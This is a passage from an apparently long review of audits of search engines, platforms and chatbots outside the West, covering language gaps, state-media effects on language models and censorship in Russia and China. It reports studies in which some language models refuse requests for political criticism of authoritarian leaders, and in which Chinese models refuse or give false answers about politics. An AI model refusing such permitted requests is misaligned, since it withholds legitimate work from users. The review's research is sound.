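Members of a community also disagree with each other. *Empire Amplifier* reports that most adults in Bishkek believe Russian is essential for getting ahead, and that people often look down on those who speak only Kyrgyz. Some middle-class parents speak mainly Russian to their children. Russia is more popular in Central Asia than the United States or China, and even academics in Kyrgyzstan disagree about whether to call Russian rule colonial. The study recruited its 15 families through personal networks, so they may have been unusually worried about the Kyrgyz language.

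This disagreement affects the audit's conclusions more than its measurements. A parent who wants a child to learn Russian can use the same figures to do the opposite of what the team advises. Escher and colleagues also propose that YouTube let users filter recommendations by language, which would leave the choice to each family. They also propose limits on repeatedly recommending Russian videos to Kyrgyz children, which would apply whatever a family wanted.

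Local researchers may not ask the neglected questions either. The people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed described India's AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes who had little contact with the communities their systems affect. The researchers acknowledged that they too came from privileged classes or castes. Hiring an auditor in Delhi rather than Boston would help with language and context, but the auditor might still not ask Dalits what to test.

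Governments could also use the argument against Western categories to dismiss any audit they dislike as foreign, since a ministry can claim to speak for local values. Sambasivan and colleagues would give the decision to the communities a system affects, which makes that claim harder to sustain. Their evidence from India, however, shows officials defending a system as neutral instead. Officials said "This is a software. It does not see faith" after police used facial recognition to identify more than a thousand people during unrest in Delhi in early 2020.

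Auditors would need local categories to check that claim to neutrality. Muslims made up 14% of India's population but 20% of prisoners awaiting trial in 2015, and Dalits and Adivasis made up 25% of the population but 34% of those prisoners. Software that never records religion or caste could still add to such gaps if police use it more in some neighbourhoods than in others. To find out whether it does, an auditor would need results by religion and caste, but Sambasivan and colleagues cite research that found little political will in India to collect or share such data.

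## Whether findings from Western and English-language audits carry over

Local audits take time and money, and many would be unnecessary if one audit's findings applied to a platform everywhere. Google and YouTube don't build a separate product for each country. If YouTube's software promotes sensational videos in Ohio, it presumably does so in Lucknow too, and an auditor would learn little by testing it in both places. On this view, the shortage of audits in Hindi or Arabic matters little.

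But an algorithm's results also depend on the material it works with. On some subjects, for example, a search engine has far more good pages to choose from in English than in Arabic. Companies put more work into moderation and safety features in some languages than in others. Language models and face-recognition services learn from examples that may come mostly from a few countries. The same software could therefore do well in English and badly in Hindi, even if nobody wrote a rule that treats Hindi differently.

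### Functionality and impact

The argument that findings carry over because a platform uses the same algorithm everywhere is stronger for functionality audits, which examine how a system works, than for impact audits, which examine what people see. If the code doesn't use a person's browsing history in one country, it probably doesn't use it in another.

Auditors outside the West already rely on Western findings. In *Is COVID-19 a hoax?*, Dabran-Zivan, Baram-Tsabari and colleagues (2023) tested Google in ten countries, including Egypt, Iraq and Kazakhstan. They decided not to imitate different kinds of user in each country, partly because Hannak and colleagues had found in 2013 that Google personalised only 11.7% of results. Relying on that finding was reasonable and saved them a great deal of work. But a low rate of personalisation doesn't show whether the results are any good, so they still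 had to read the pages in each language to judge their quality.

Even findings about how a system works may not hold everywhere, because a company can enable a feature in one country but not another. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues also say that Google uses separate language and retrieval models for different countries. They don't document this, but if they are right, Google Search is only loosely a single algorithm.

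### Suicide-helpline notices on Google

When a search suggests that someone may be suicidal, Google can show a box with a local helpline number above the results. In *Algorithms without frontiers?*, Scherr, Arendt and Haim tested how often the box appeared in 17 countries and 16 languages. They ran about 1.6 million automated searches in March and April 2021, using Amazon's servers in each country, and compared the results with a similar test from 2017. Some searches suggested that the user intended self-harm, and others asked for help. A third set had nothing to do with suicide and never triggered the box.

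The study's most useful comparison was between languages within the same country. The table shows how often the box appeared in the week of 14 March.

| Searches sent from | Language | After searches suggesting self-harm | After searches for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 100% | 68.3% |
| United States | Spanish | 94.0% | 25.4% |
| Canada | French | 99.3% | 62.0% |
| India | English | 100% | 68.4% |
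| India | Hindi | 12.9% | 0% |
| India | Telugu | 0% | 0% |
| Singapore | English | 100% | 68.9% |
| Singapore | Mandarin | 0% | 0% |
| Hong Kong | English | 92.3% | 31.6% |
| Hong Kong | Mandarin | 0% | 0% |

An American audit in English would have found that the box works well in an emergency. That finding would have been accurate for English searches in India but badly wrong for Hindi ones. The difference probably reflects how much work Google had done in each language, although a phrase that clearly signals a crisis in English may be more ambiguous in translation. A shortage of Hindi web pages can't be the reason, because Google writes the box itself and needs only a phone number and a list of trigger phrases.

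Whether the box appeared also depended on the country. It never appeared in South Africa or Bahrain, even for searches in English, so Google had apparently not introduced it there. Its absence from Arabic searches in Bahrain is therefore not evidence of how Google handles Arabic.

One finding about how the feature works did carry over. Wherever the box appeared, it appeared more often after searches that suggested self-harm than after searches for help. Someone who noticed this weakness in the United States could have guessed that it existed in Germany or Japan, but not how often people there saw the box.

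The rates also changed over time. Between 2017 and 2021, the rate after searches suggesting self-harm rose by 72 percentage points in South Korea and 68 in Germany but fell by about two in India. By 2021, searches for help triggered the box more often in Germany (76.2%) than in any English-speaking country, so English speakers aren't always served best. In a further round of English searches that began on 30 March, the rate after searches for help was still 68.3% in the United States but only about 37% in Canada, Singapore and India. Scherr and colleagues present this as a difference between countries, but the four countries had had similar rates two weeks earlier, so Google may have been adjusting the feature during the study. The company didn't answer the researchers' questions.

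Stanford's *Suicide prevention content in multiple languages on major platforms* covers Google, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and reports that supportive content appeared more often in wealthy European and East Asian countries than in other regions.

### Search results and the supply of pages

Ordinary search results depend on what other people have published. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues searched for three conspiracy theories about COVID-19: that 5G phone masts cause it, that it is a hoax, and that it is a biological weapon. In April and May 2022, they searched in English, Arabic, Russian and Hebrew and collected the first ten results from each country, 330 in all. Readers with a background in science scored every page.

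In English, 52% of the results were of high scientific quality, compared with 23% in Arabic and 4% in Russian. At least moderately conspiratorial pages made up 18% of the English results and 39% of the Russian ones. But within each language, the results hardly varied by country, so a Nigerian searching in English saw much the same pages as an American.

These figures overstate the quality of the English results in some respects. More than 40% of the English results came from scientific journals, while none of the results in the other languages did. The quality score rewarded named experts and lists of references, which journals always have. But 99% of the Arabic results were free of serious scientific errors, compared with 89% of the English ones, and the Arabic pages were also easier to read. The Russian results look worse on nearly every measure. However, the whole comparison rests on three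 searches per language, and it covers far fewer than 330 different pages because most pages turned up in several countries.

Two other studies support the finding that language matters more than location. In *Googling in Russian Abroad* (2023), Toepfl, Ryzhova and colleagues collected 8,800 results for searches about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, made in November 2020 from Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Germany and the United States. People who searched in Russian got a similar picture of the pandemic wherever they were, and websites linked to the Kremlin helped make the conspiracy theories visible. An auditor in Berlin can therefore learn a good deal about Google's Russian results without putting anyone in Moscow at risk. Technion's *Your Chance of Finding Quality Scientific Information on Google* (2021) reports that searches for scientific terms in Israel gave better results in English than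 in Hebrew or Arabic. Most of that difference was in how well the pages suited young readers, not in their accuracy.

Politics can also affect the supply of pages. Von Nordheim and colleagues (2023), in *The different worlds of Google*, compared search results about conspiracy theories in 12 countries and found that they were less enlightening where journalists had less freedom. The pattern disappeared in countries where people speak a global language such as English or Portuguese. A country with a weak press seems to get better results if it shares a language with countries whose press is stronger.

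Dabran-Zivan and colleagues assume that the gap between languages comes from the available pages, not from a bias in Google's ranking. Their audit can't confirm this because it recorded only what Google showed. Even if they are right, Google could still translate good pages from another language, as they suggest, or rank reliable sources higher where conspiracy theories are common.

Some harmful material also circulates mainly in a language other than English, so an English-language audit would miss it. In *Deradicalizing YouTube*, Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2022) studied religiously intolerant videos in Arabic, including how to detect them and how YouTube personalises them. English-language research on YouTube and the American far right could have given researchers reason to suspect that YouTube recommends such videos, but it couldn't have measured the problem. However, an audit of Arabic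 videos alone can't show whether YouTube handles Arabic worse than English. The audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan came closer to answering this kind of question because it compared languages directly.

### Indian faces and voices

Commercial face recognition is probably the purest case of one algorithm used worldwide. Developers in Delhi and Boston can send photographs to the same service and get answers from the same model. If the answers are worse in Delhi, differences in local web pages can't be the reason.

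The three Indian audits that Galdon Clavell and Magaard count all concern commercial services like these. Jain and Parsheera tested four face-processing services in 2021, and Jaiswal and colleagues tested face-recognition services in 2022, trying to make them fail. Mishra and Gorana tested commercial speech recognition on Indian users. All three teams adapted the method of *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit in which Buolamwini and Gebru compared how accurately commercial software classified the gender of people with different skin tones.

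All three found that services which did well on Western test sets did much worse on Indian faces and voices. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't give the error rates, so the size of the drop isn't clear from their account. Mishra and Gorana also found that mistakes in the labels on recordings can distort an audit's results. An auditor using poorly transcribed Indian recordings may blame the software for the transcriber's errors.

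*Gender Shades* carried over to India in one sense, by giving researchers there a method and a good reason to expect problems. But they couldn't learn from its error rates how often a service would fail on Indian faces, which an Indian police force or bank would need to know.

### State media and language models

Developers train the language models behind chatbots on text from all over the world, and the models can answer in dozens of languages. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether governments that control their media also influence what these models write. Five of the paper's six studies are about China.

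The first study looked for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training language models. State-coordinated media here means 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The team looked for five-word sequences that these articles shared with about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. Two documents counted as a match if their similarity score was at least 0.2. For example, if each document has 100 different five-word sequences and they share 20, the score is 20 ÷ √(100 × 100) = 0.2.

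More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed those sites would miss most of the copies.

Waight and colleagues report 41 times as many matches for state text as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it counts copies of state text on any website but only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia itself. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state text was still about 12 times as common.

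The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data. The team chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. A model is unlikely to produce the same ten words by chance, so this is good evidence that the training data included such text, but it doesn't show how much.

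In the third study, the team trained separate copies of Llama 2, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, on scripted news, on other Chinese state-controlled news about similar topics, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. The team then asked 144 questions about China and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese.

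Training on scripted articles could change a model's answers substantially. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was. After training on 64,000 of these articles, the model called China a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese, followed by languages with overlapping writing systems, such as Japanese, but English answers shifted too.

This is the only one of the six studies in which the team controlled the training data, so it provides the best evidence of cause and effect. But the experiment doesn't closely match how companies train their models. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese articles last, and models tend to be influenced most by their most recent training data. The team also added state text without removing anything, whereas censorship removes criticism from the web before a developer can collect it.

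The fourth study put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which language each had come from. For GPT-3.5, nine research assistants picked the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. In a larger test with language models as judges, the Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the bigger gap.

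An English-language audit of GPT-4o would therefore have missed how the model describes the Chinese government when asked in Chinese. But comparing the answers doesn't establish which is more accurate. An English answer could be too harsh, and Chinese writers might praise their country without any prompting from the state. The fourth study's results can't distinguish these explanations from state control, so the team needed the training experiment.

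The fifth study repeated the test with questions from real people, in case the researchers' own questions were unusual. It used 822 Chinese prompts people had typed into ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. The answers to Chinese prompts were again more favourable. The team also examined a broader set of political requests made to ChatGPT in Chinese. Half were for help writing something, such as a school essay or a work document, so the slant could end up in text that other people read without knowing a chatbot had produced it.

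The sixth study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. The team asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country's government and leaders, in both that language and English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the local-language answers were to its government, relative to the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

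Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this result is only a correlation. They ruled out a few simple alternative explanations. The pattern disappeared when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so those languages don't just produce more flattering text about every government. The pattern held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the language of comparison.

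The researchers argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together, but they don't claim that any single study settles the matter. Their measure of state media captures only part of what the Chinese state influences, and nobody outside the companies can train a commercial model without state media to see what changes. They also believe that the influence has so far been indirect and probably unintentional, so the paper is not evidence that Beijing planted text to manipulate American chatbots. That is a fair reading of the evidence, because the training experiment shows that state text can have this effect and the memorised phrases show that commercial models were trained on some of it, but how much of the gap in GPT-4o comes from state text is unknown.

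Waight and colleagues tested most of the commercial models in 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since replaced them. For the paper's companion website, the team tested newer models, repeating the memorisation test and the comparisons between Chinese and English and between countries. Despite two years of model improvements and safety work, every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases.

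A company could hide differences between its chatbot's answers in different languages by having the chatbot translate every question into English first. Users would then get the same answer in every language, but state media could still influence that answer, and auditors would lose their best way of detecting that influence.

### The reports about American models and authoritarian leaders

In August 2026 several reports claimed that American AI models avoid criticising authoritarian leaders. The claim comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study published in July that tested refusals directly. Osmonbekov (2026) discussed it alongside the *Nature* paper in a *Fortune* article, *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*. Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and the study covered one of Meta's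 own models as well as its competitors'.

The board tested ten models in March 2026. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place it picked four targets, such as the head of state, a named leader or the government as a whole. It wrote seven requests about each target and sent each request five times to each model. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable answer. The board sent all the requests in English from Australia.

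Two of the seven requests asked for criticism, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these when the target was in a restrictive country and 14% when it was in a permissive one. Reviewers who checked a sample by hand agreed with the automatic sorting of refusals 97% of the time. The models showed no significant difference in how often they refused to give a yes-or-no opinion about a government, but their answers were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because it could be dangerous.

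The models behind these averages differed widely. According to Osmonbekov, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for criticism. One of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models refused every request for a flyer about Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand (five requests each), but wrote every flyer about Donald Trump and King Charles. A general rule against mocking monarchs can't explain these refusals, since the model wrote the flyers about Charles. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused to criticise Xi and the Thai king but wrote every flyer about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

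The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. Developers may have trained the models to be careful with requests that could endanger someone, or the models may reflect local laws described in their training data. Some refusals cited such laws, including Thailand's ban on insulting the king in output from Gemini 3 Pro, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of what caused it.

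The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics*, a later AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, merges the two studies. It attributes the refusals to training data and safety mechanisms and calls them a reflection of Chinese-style censorship. The Oversight Board measured the refusals but has no evidence about training data. That evidence comes from Waight and colleagues, who didn't set out to measure refusals. The board's averages also include two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so 34% is not a figure for American models alone. The results for Claude, Gemini and Llama do show that some American models refuse.

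The study also shows that an audit's findings can fail to carry over even when the language stays the same. An auditor who asked Claude only for flyers about Trump and King Charles would have found no refusals. The board changed the country and kept the language constant, while most of Waight and colleagues' tests did the reverse. Neither study asked for a flyer against the Saudi crown prince in Arabic, so neither can show whether a Saudi user would meet more refusals than the board did from Australia.

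### Mandarin, Arabic and Hindi

Audits now cover American chatbots in Mandarin fairly well. Waight and colleagues ran their own tests and cite several earlier comparisons of Chinese and English answers, including one of 11 models by Guey and colleagues in 2025. These comparisons mostly concern politics, so they don't establish whether a chatbot gives equally good medical or legal advice in Chinese. The helpline study found no notices for Mandarin searches on Google in Singapore or Hong Kong, but it had no server in mainland China, where Google's search engine is blocked. On Chinese platforms, the Douyin experiments cover the variety of recommended news. Research on censorship in Chinese-made models is separate and has its own methods.

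There is more evidence about Arabic search and video than about Arabic chatbots. Auditors have examined Google's results on conspiracy theories and scientific terms, as well as religious intolerance on YouTube. The 37-country comparison excluded Arabic because no single country has 70% of its speakers. That threshold made it easier to link a language to one government's media, but it left out a language that many authoritarian governments share. Arabic would be a good test of von Nordheim and colleagues' claim that a shared language protects people from a weak local press, since most Arabic-speaking countries restrict their press.

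Researchers have also begun to test whether models work well enough in Arabic for sensitive tasks. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compared Arabic and English language models on calls to Lebanon's national suicide-prevention helpline. The study tested a possible tool rather than auditing a service people already use, but it could reveal problems before a helpline depends on the software.

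Hindi has the least evidence of the three, though more than the zero studies counted in the review by Urman and colleagues. Scherr and colleagues searched in Hindi in 2021, so the review either missed their study or recorded it among the papers covering several languages. Someone in Lucknow who searched in Hindi for help with suicidal thoughts in March 2021 would not have seen a helpline number from Google, but the study did not assess whether the pages in the ordinary results offered one. The comparison of press freedom and chatbot answers also includes India, presumably in Hindi, the only official language of the national government besides English. It tested how models describe India's government and leaders, but not what they tell people about their health, their legal rights or members of other castes and religions.

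## What audits under authoritarian governments have found

Auditors can test from abroad what people in Russia or China can find online. For example, someone in Toronto can type a dissident's name into a Chinese search engine and count the results. To see what Yandex shows users in Russia, a researcher in Zurich can use a VPN (virtual private network), which passes traffic through a computer in Russia so that the search appears to come from there. Chatbots are often easier to test because many developers let outsiders send questions automatically or download the model.

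Personalised feeds are harder to audit than search engines because a feed depends on an account's history, and a Chinese account may be tied to a real identity. Government systems are mostly closed to outsiders, so researchers know far more about what search engines hide in authoritarian countries than about how the authorities score people.

Even search is only partly open to researchers abroad. *Missing Links* (2023), a study of Chinese platforms by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, reports that more than one in six websites in its sample of Chinese search results would not load from Toronto. A VPN can get around such blocks, but its servers aren't always in the country the provider advertises.

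### The Smart Voting audit

Before Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny ran Smart Voting, a project whose website and app told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. A company called Woolintertrade, which had registered "Smart Voting" as a trademark in July, sued Google and Yandex. On 3 September a Moscow court ordered both companies to stop using the phrase as a keyword in search results. The court didn't explain how to do this, and Yandex said publicly that the order was unclear. On 7 September the authorities blocked the Smart Voting website.

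Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars (2022), in *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies*, tested whether the two companies obeyed. They programmed a Firefox browser to open each search engine, type the Russian for "Smart Voting", save the first page of results and close. Each search used a new browser with no history, and a VPN made the browser appear to be in Saint Petersburg. The team planned four rounds a day from 10 to 20 September, but missed some on three of those days because of technical problems.

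The searches produced 731 links to 119 different pages. Two Russian speakers read every page and recorded whether it supported or opposed Smart Voting and whether it promoted a conspiracy theory. In an appendix, Makhortykh and colleagues report that the two readers agreed on political bias for 80% of the pages and on conspiracy theories for 78%, and settled the rest by discussion.

Both companies continued to show results. Google kept linking to sites run by Navalny's team, including the one the government had blocked. Yandex linked to the Smart Voting site on only one day, 13 September, and to no other page from the team. Between 20% and 40% of Yandex's links went to blogs, most of them anonymous and many favourable to the Kremlin.

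About half the links on each search engine were neutral. Nearly all of Google's other links supported Smart Voting, whereas on Yandex opposing pages consistently outnumbered supporting ones. Yandex also gave more prominence to conspiracy theories, such as a claim by officials that the Pentagon was behind the project. On 11 September, however, 16% of Google's links also went to pages that promoted a conspiracy theory.

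Makhortykh and colleagues conclude that Yandex removed the campaign's links, probably because the law required it to drop blacklisted sites rather than because of the court order. Their conclusion is likely correct, but they began collecting results after both the order and the block, so they had no earlier Yandex results for comparison.

Removal alone can't explain the difference between the two search engines, so Yandex must also have been choosing or ranking other pages differently. On 11 September, 22% of Google's links went to the campaign's own sites, 12% to social media and 3% to pages critical of Smart Voting. If Google had dropped all the campaign sites and social media, critical pages would have made up only about 5% of what remained. On Yandex they made up roughly a quarter or more.

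Yandex could have promoted the Pentagon story without anyone telling it to favour the government, because it may rank conspiracy theories highly in general. The Moscow Times (2021) reported a University of Zurich study of five search engines in which more than half of Yandex's first-page results for terms such as "flat earth" promoted conspiracy theories, the largest share of the five.

While Google Search was still directing Russians to the Smart Voting campaign, other parts of the company were helping to hide its lists of recommended candidates. On 17 September, the first day of voting, Google and Apple removed the Smart Voting app from their stores. Sources told the news agency AFP that the Russian authorities had threatened to arrest the companies' local staff. Two days later, according to The Moscow Times' *Google Blocks Russian Opposition Voting Recommendations* (2021), Navalny's allies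 said that Google had also blocked two Google Docs and two YouTube videos containing the lists, after requests from Russia's media regulator. AFP journalists in Russia could not open them.

Google's figures can't show how often this happens. Russia sent the company more removal requests than any other country, and more than 90% of them concerned copyright. Makhortykh and colleagues point out that nobody can tell how many of the copyright requests were really political. The Smart Voting order itself came from a trademark case.

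### Yandex during the war in Ukraine

Yandex attracted more attention after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In March, DFRLab's *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* (2022) reported that the search engine was limiting what visitors with Russian internet addresses could find about the invasion. The BBC's *Ukraine war* describes dozens of searches on Yandex and Google between June and October 2022 and reports that Russian propaganda dominated Yandex's results.

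*Algorithmically Curated Lies* (2024) reports which sources search engines returned for wartime misinformation about American "biolabs" in Ukraine. In June 2022, Russian state-sponsored sources made up 89.5% of Yandex's results for searches in Russian and 38.4% for searches in Ukrainian. Google did better, but state-sponsored sources still made up 42.9% of its Russian-language results. Mainstream media supplied at least two thirds of Google's results in every other language tested, but only about a quarter in Russian.

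*Who Provides the Largest Megaphone?* (2023) seems to contradict this, because it found that Google returned Russian state media at a higher rate than Yandex. But it also found that Yandex favoured state media more strongly relative to how much news it showed. Suppose, for example, that Google's first ten results include eight news pages, four from state media, and Yandex's include four news pages, three from state media. Google shows more state media, but state media make up half of its news and three quarters of Yandex's.

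The two studies also searched for different things. The biolabs audit followed a single story that suited the Kremlin, so it is better evidence of how Yandex handles propaganda. The other study took its searches from Google Trends, which tracks what people look for, so it is better evidence of what Russians see from day to day, although it compared state media with only five independent outlets.

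Yandex also has users outside Russia. Kravets, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023), in *Different platforms, different plots?*, examined it as a channel for Russian influence in Belarus during the COVID-19 pandemic. *SWARM* (2026) covers a much wider area. It uses searches linked to Russian propaganda, sent in January 2024 to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo from the United States, India, Qatar, Brazil, Poland and Germany. The searches returned more than 1.3 million results, which led to 30,265 different pages.

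None of those searches came from Russia, so the data can't establish what Yandex shows Russians. Toepfl and colleagues found that location made little difference to Google's Russian-language results about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, but this may not be true of Yandex. If DFRLab is right that Yandex treated Russian addresses differently in 2022, searching from Warsaw is a poor way to learn what users in Moscow see.

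Yandex's search results now matter to more people. Its share of Russian searches grew from about half at the time of the Smart Voting audit to about 70% by April 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex captures 70% of Russia's search market, outpacing Google* (2026).

### Search censorship in China

A search may return nothing because the results are censored or because there is nothing to find. Citizen Lab distinguished the two by using searches that should always return something. On Bing, for example, the researchers searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or a dissident's name. Many pages mention Microsoft, so if Bing returned nothing, the name must have triggered a block.

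Most of the censorship on the three web search engines was subtler. For sensitive searches, they returned results only from approved websites, mostly state-approved news outlets. To detect this, the researchers limited sensitive searches to microsoft.com, which was unlikely to be on any approved list. If no results came back, the search engine was restricting its sources.

A program then repeatedly removed parts of the search text until it had found the exact words responsible. This prevented some embarrassing mistakes. For example, the social network Weibo restricted searches for Henryk Wieniawski, a Polish violinist, because the Chinese spelling of his name contains the word for "Winnie", and people mock Xi Jinping by comparing him to Winnie the Pooh.

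In October 2022, Citizen Lab tested the names of 18,863 well-known people on eight platforms. Of these names, 1,054 were restricted on at least one platform, usually for political reasons. The table shows the results for the three web search engines and how many of 326 websites each allowed in answers to restricted searches. Baidu and Sogou had several lists of approved sites.

| | Names restricted | Approved websites |
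|---|---|---|
| Sogou | 282 | 13 to 67 |
| Baidu | 219 | 70 or 301 |
| Bing | 189 | 92 |

In a larger test in February 2023, Citizen Lab used 505,903 keywords that researchers had already found on Chinese censorship lists and discovered 60,774 combinations of words that at least one platform censored. It also began testing text from daily news articles and found that companies add rules as events happen. After the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, Baidu blocked searches that combined "arrest warrant" with the names of Putin and Xi.

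According to the study, Microsoft's Bing censored politics and religion more broadly than Baidu, its Chinese competitor, while Baidu censored pornography and crime more broadly. Baidu had far more rules, including 559 that contained the character for Xi's surname. Bing had only one such rule, but it covered every search containing that character. To account for these differences in breadth, the researchers counted how many web pages contained the words in each rule.

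This measure may exaggerate Bing's political censorship, because it counts pages with everyday words that contain the character for Xi, such as the usual word for "study". Citizen Lab noticed that Bing sometimes let a banned phrase through depending on the characters next to it, so Bing may not have restricted all searches for those words. Bing also restricted slightly fewer names than Baidu. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that an American company will necessarily censor less in China, but weaker on whether Bing or Baidu censors more.

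The researchers tested Bing through a VPN in China and the other seven platforms from Toronto, so they would have missed any rules that those platforms apply only to visitors in China. They measured only the automatic censorship of searches. A search on Weibo may return nothing even if it passes every filter, because moderators have already deleted the posts.

Despite these limits, this is one of the most thorough tests of Chinese platforms, and it covers Weibo, which the review by Urman and colleagues does not.

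### Social media in Russia

Social media posts are easier to compare across countries than feeds, because an auditor can check whether the same post is available in each place. Knockel, Dalek and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for VK, a large Russian social network, in *Not OK on VK*, another Citizen Lab report. They found that VK blocked 94,942 videos, 1,569 community accounts and 787 personal accounts in Russia. The blocked material included independent news, LGBTIQ content, and posts about protests, Ukraine and Belarus. In Canada, VK mostly blocked music videos and other entertainment.

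The researchers also collected more than 300 of the legal reasons VK gave for blocking videos. The rate of takedown orders rose thirtyfold in the eight months after the invasion of Ukraine. This is stronger evidence of government involvement than the Yandex audits offer, because the Yandex researchers had to infer the reason from the results.

Tracking Exposed, a non-profit that studies social media algorithms, discovered TikTok's restrictions in Russia partly by accident. It had set up automated browsers to compare what TikTok showed in Russia and Ukraine, using VPNs and home internet addresses. In early March 2022, its searches from Russian addresses began to fail. *TikTok content restriction in Russia* (Romano, Faddoul and colleagues, 2022) found that TikTok had made all videos from foreign accounts unavailable in Russia, including those of the BBC, the United Nations and Will Smith.

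After Russia passed a law against "fake" news about its army, TikTok announced that it was suspending livestreams and new uploads. It didn't disclose that it was also hiding older foreign videos. Romano and colleagues could tell that TikTok was responsible because its servers still responded to requests from Russia, returning the details of a foreign account but none of its videos. If a Russian internet provider had been blocking TikTok, the servers would have been unreachable.

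The report estimates that Russians lost 95% of the videos they could previously watch. The researchers based this figure on TikTok's user numbers, not a count of videos. About 5% of users were in Russia, so they assumed that 95% of videos came from abroad, which holds only if Russians post about as much as everyone else. The loss to an ordinary user was probably smaller, since many foreign videos would never have appeared in a Russian's feed.

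The ban on new uploads was also easy to evade at first. Tracking Exposed found that people could still post from Russia until 25 March, and that pro-war videos dominated until then. The ratio of pro-war to anti-war videos posted was ten times what it had been before the ban.

In July 2022 the group ran a later test of the feed itself, using a puppet account in Russia that followed the state news outlet Sputnik. Tracking Exposed reported that a Sputnik video from May appeared in the puppet's feed, although TikTok said it shouldn't be available and Sputnik's own profile page didn't show it. Anyone who checked only profile pages would have concluded that TikTok was enforcing its ban. The example shows that banned videos could appear in a feed, but not how often real users saw them.

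Romano and colleagues argue that TikTok went further than Russian law required. Platforma's *Big Tech and Russian Wartime Censorship* similarly accuses Western technology companies of frequently over-complying with Russian demands between 2022 and 2025. The Smart Voting audit found a partial exception, since Google Search kept linking to a site the government had blocked.

### Refusals by Chinese chatbots

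Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a chatbot to the public. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) tested whether models from Chinese companies withhold more political information than American ones.

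Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, each asking the model to describe a person, event, law or institution. The subjects came from events that the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put every question to nine models in 100 separate conversations, in random order, though they couldn't complete all 100 with Baidu's Ernie Bot. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable". The table shows the refusal rates for seven of the models when the questions were in Chinese.

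| Model | Developed in | Tested | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | United States | 2023 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0% |

The rates for GPT-4 and the standard version of Llama 2 were also between 0% and 2.8%.

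Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models and about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which are also Chinese. Inaccurate answers are therefore weaker evidence of censorship than refusals, and they can also occur because a model lacks the relevant information.

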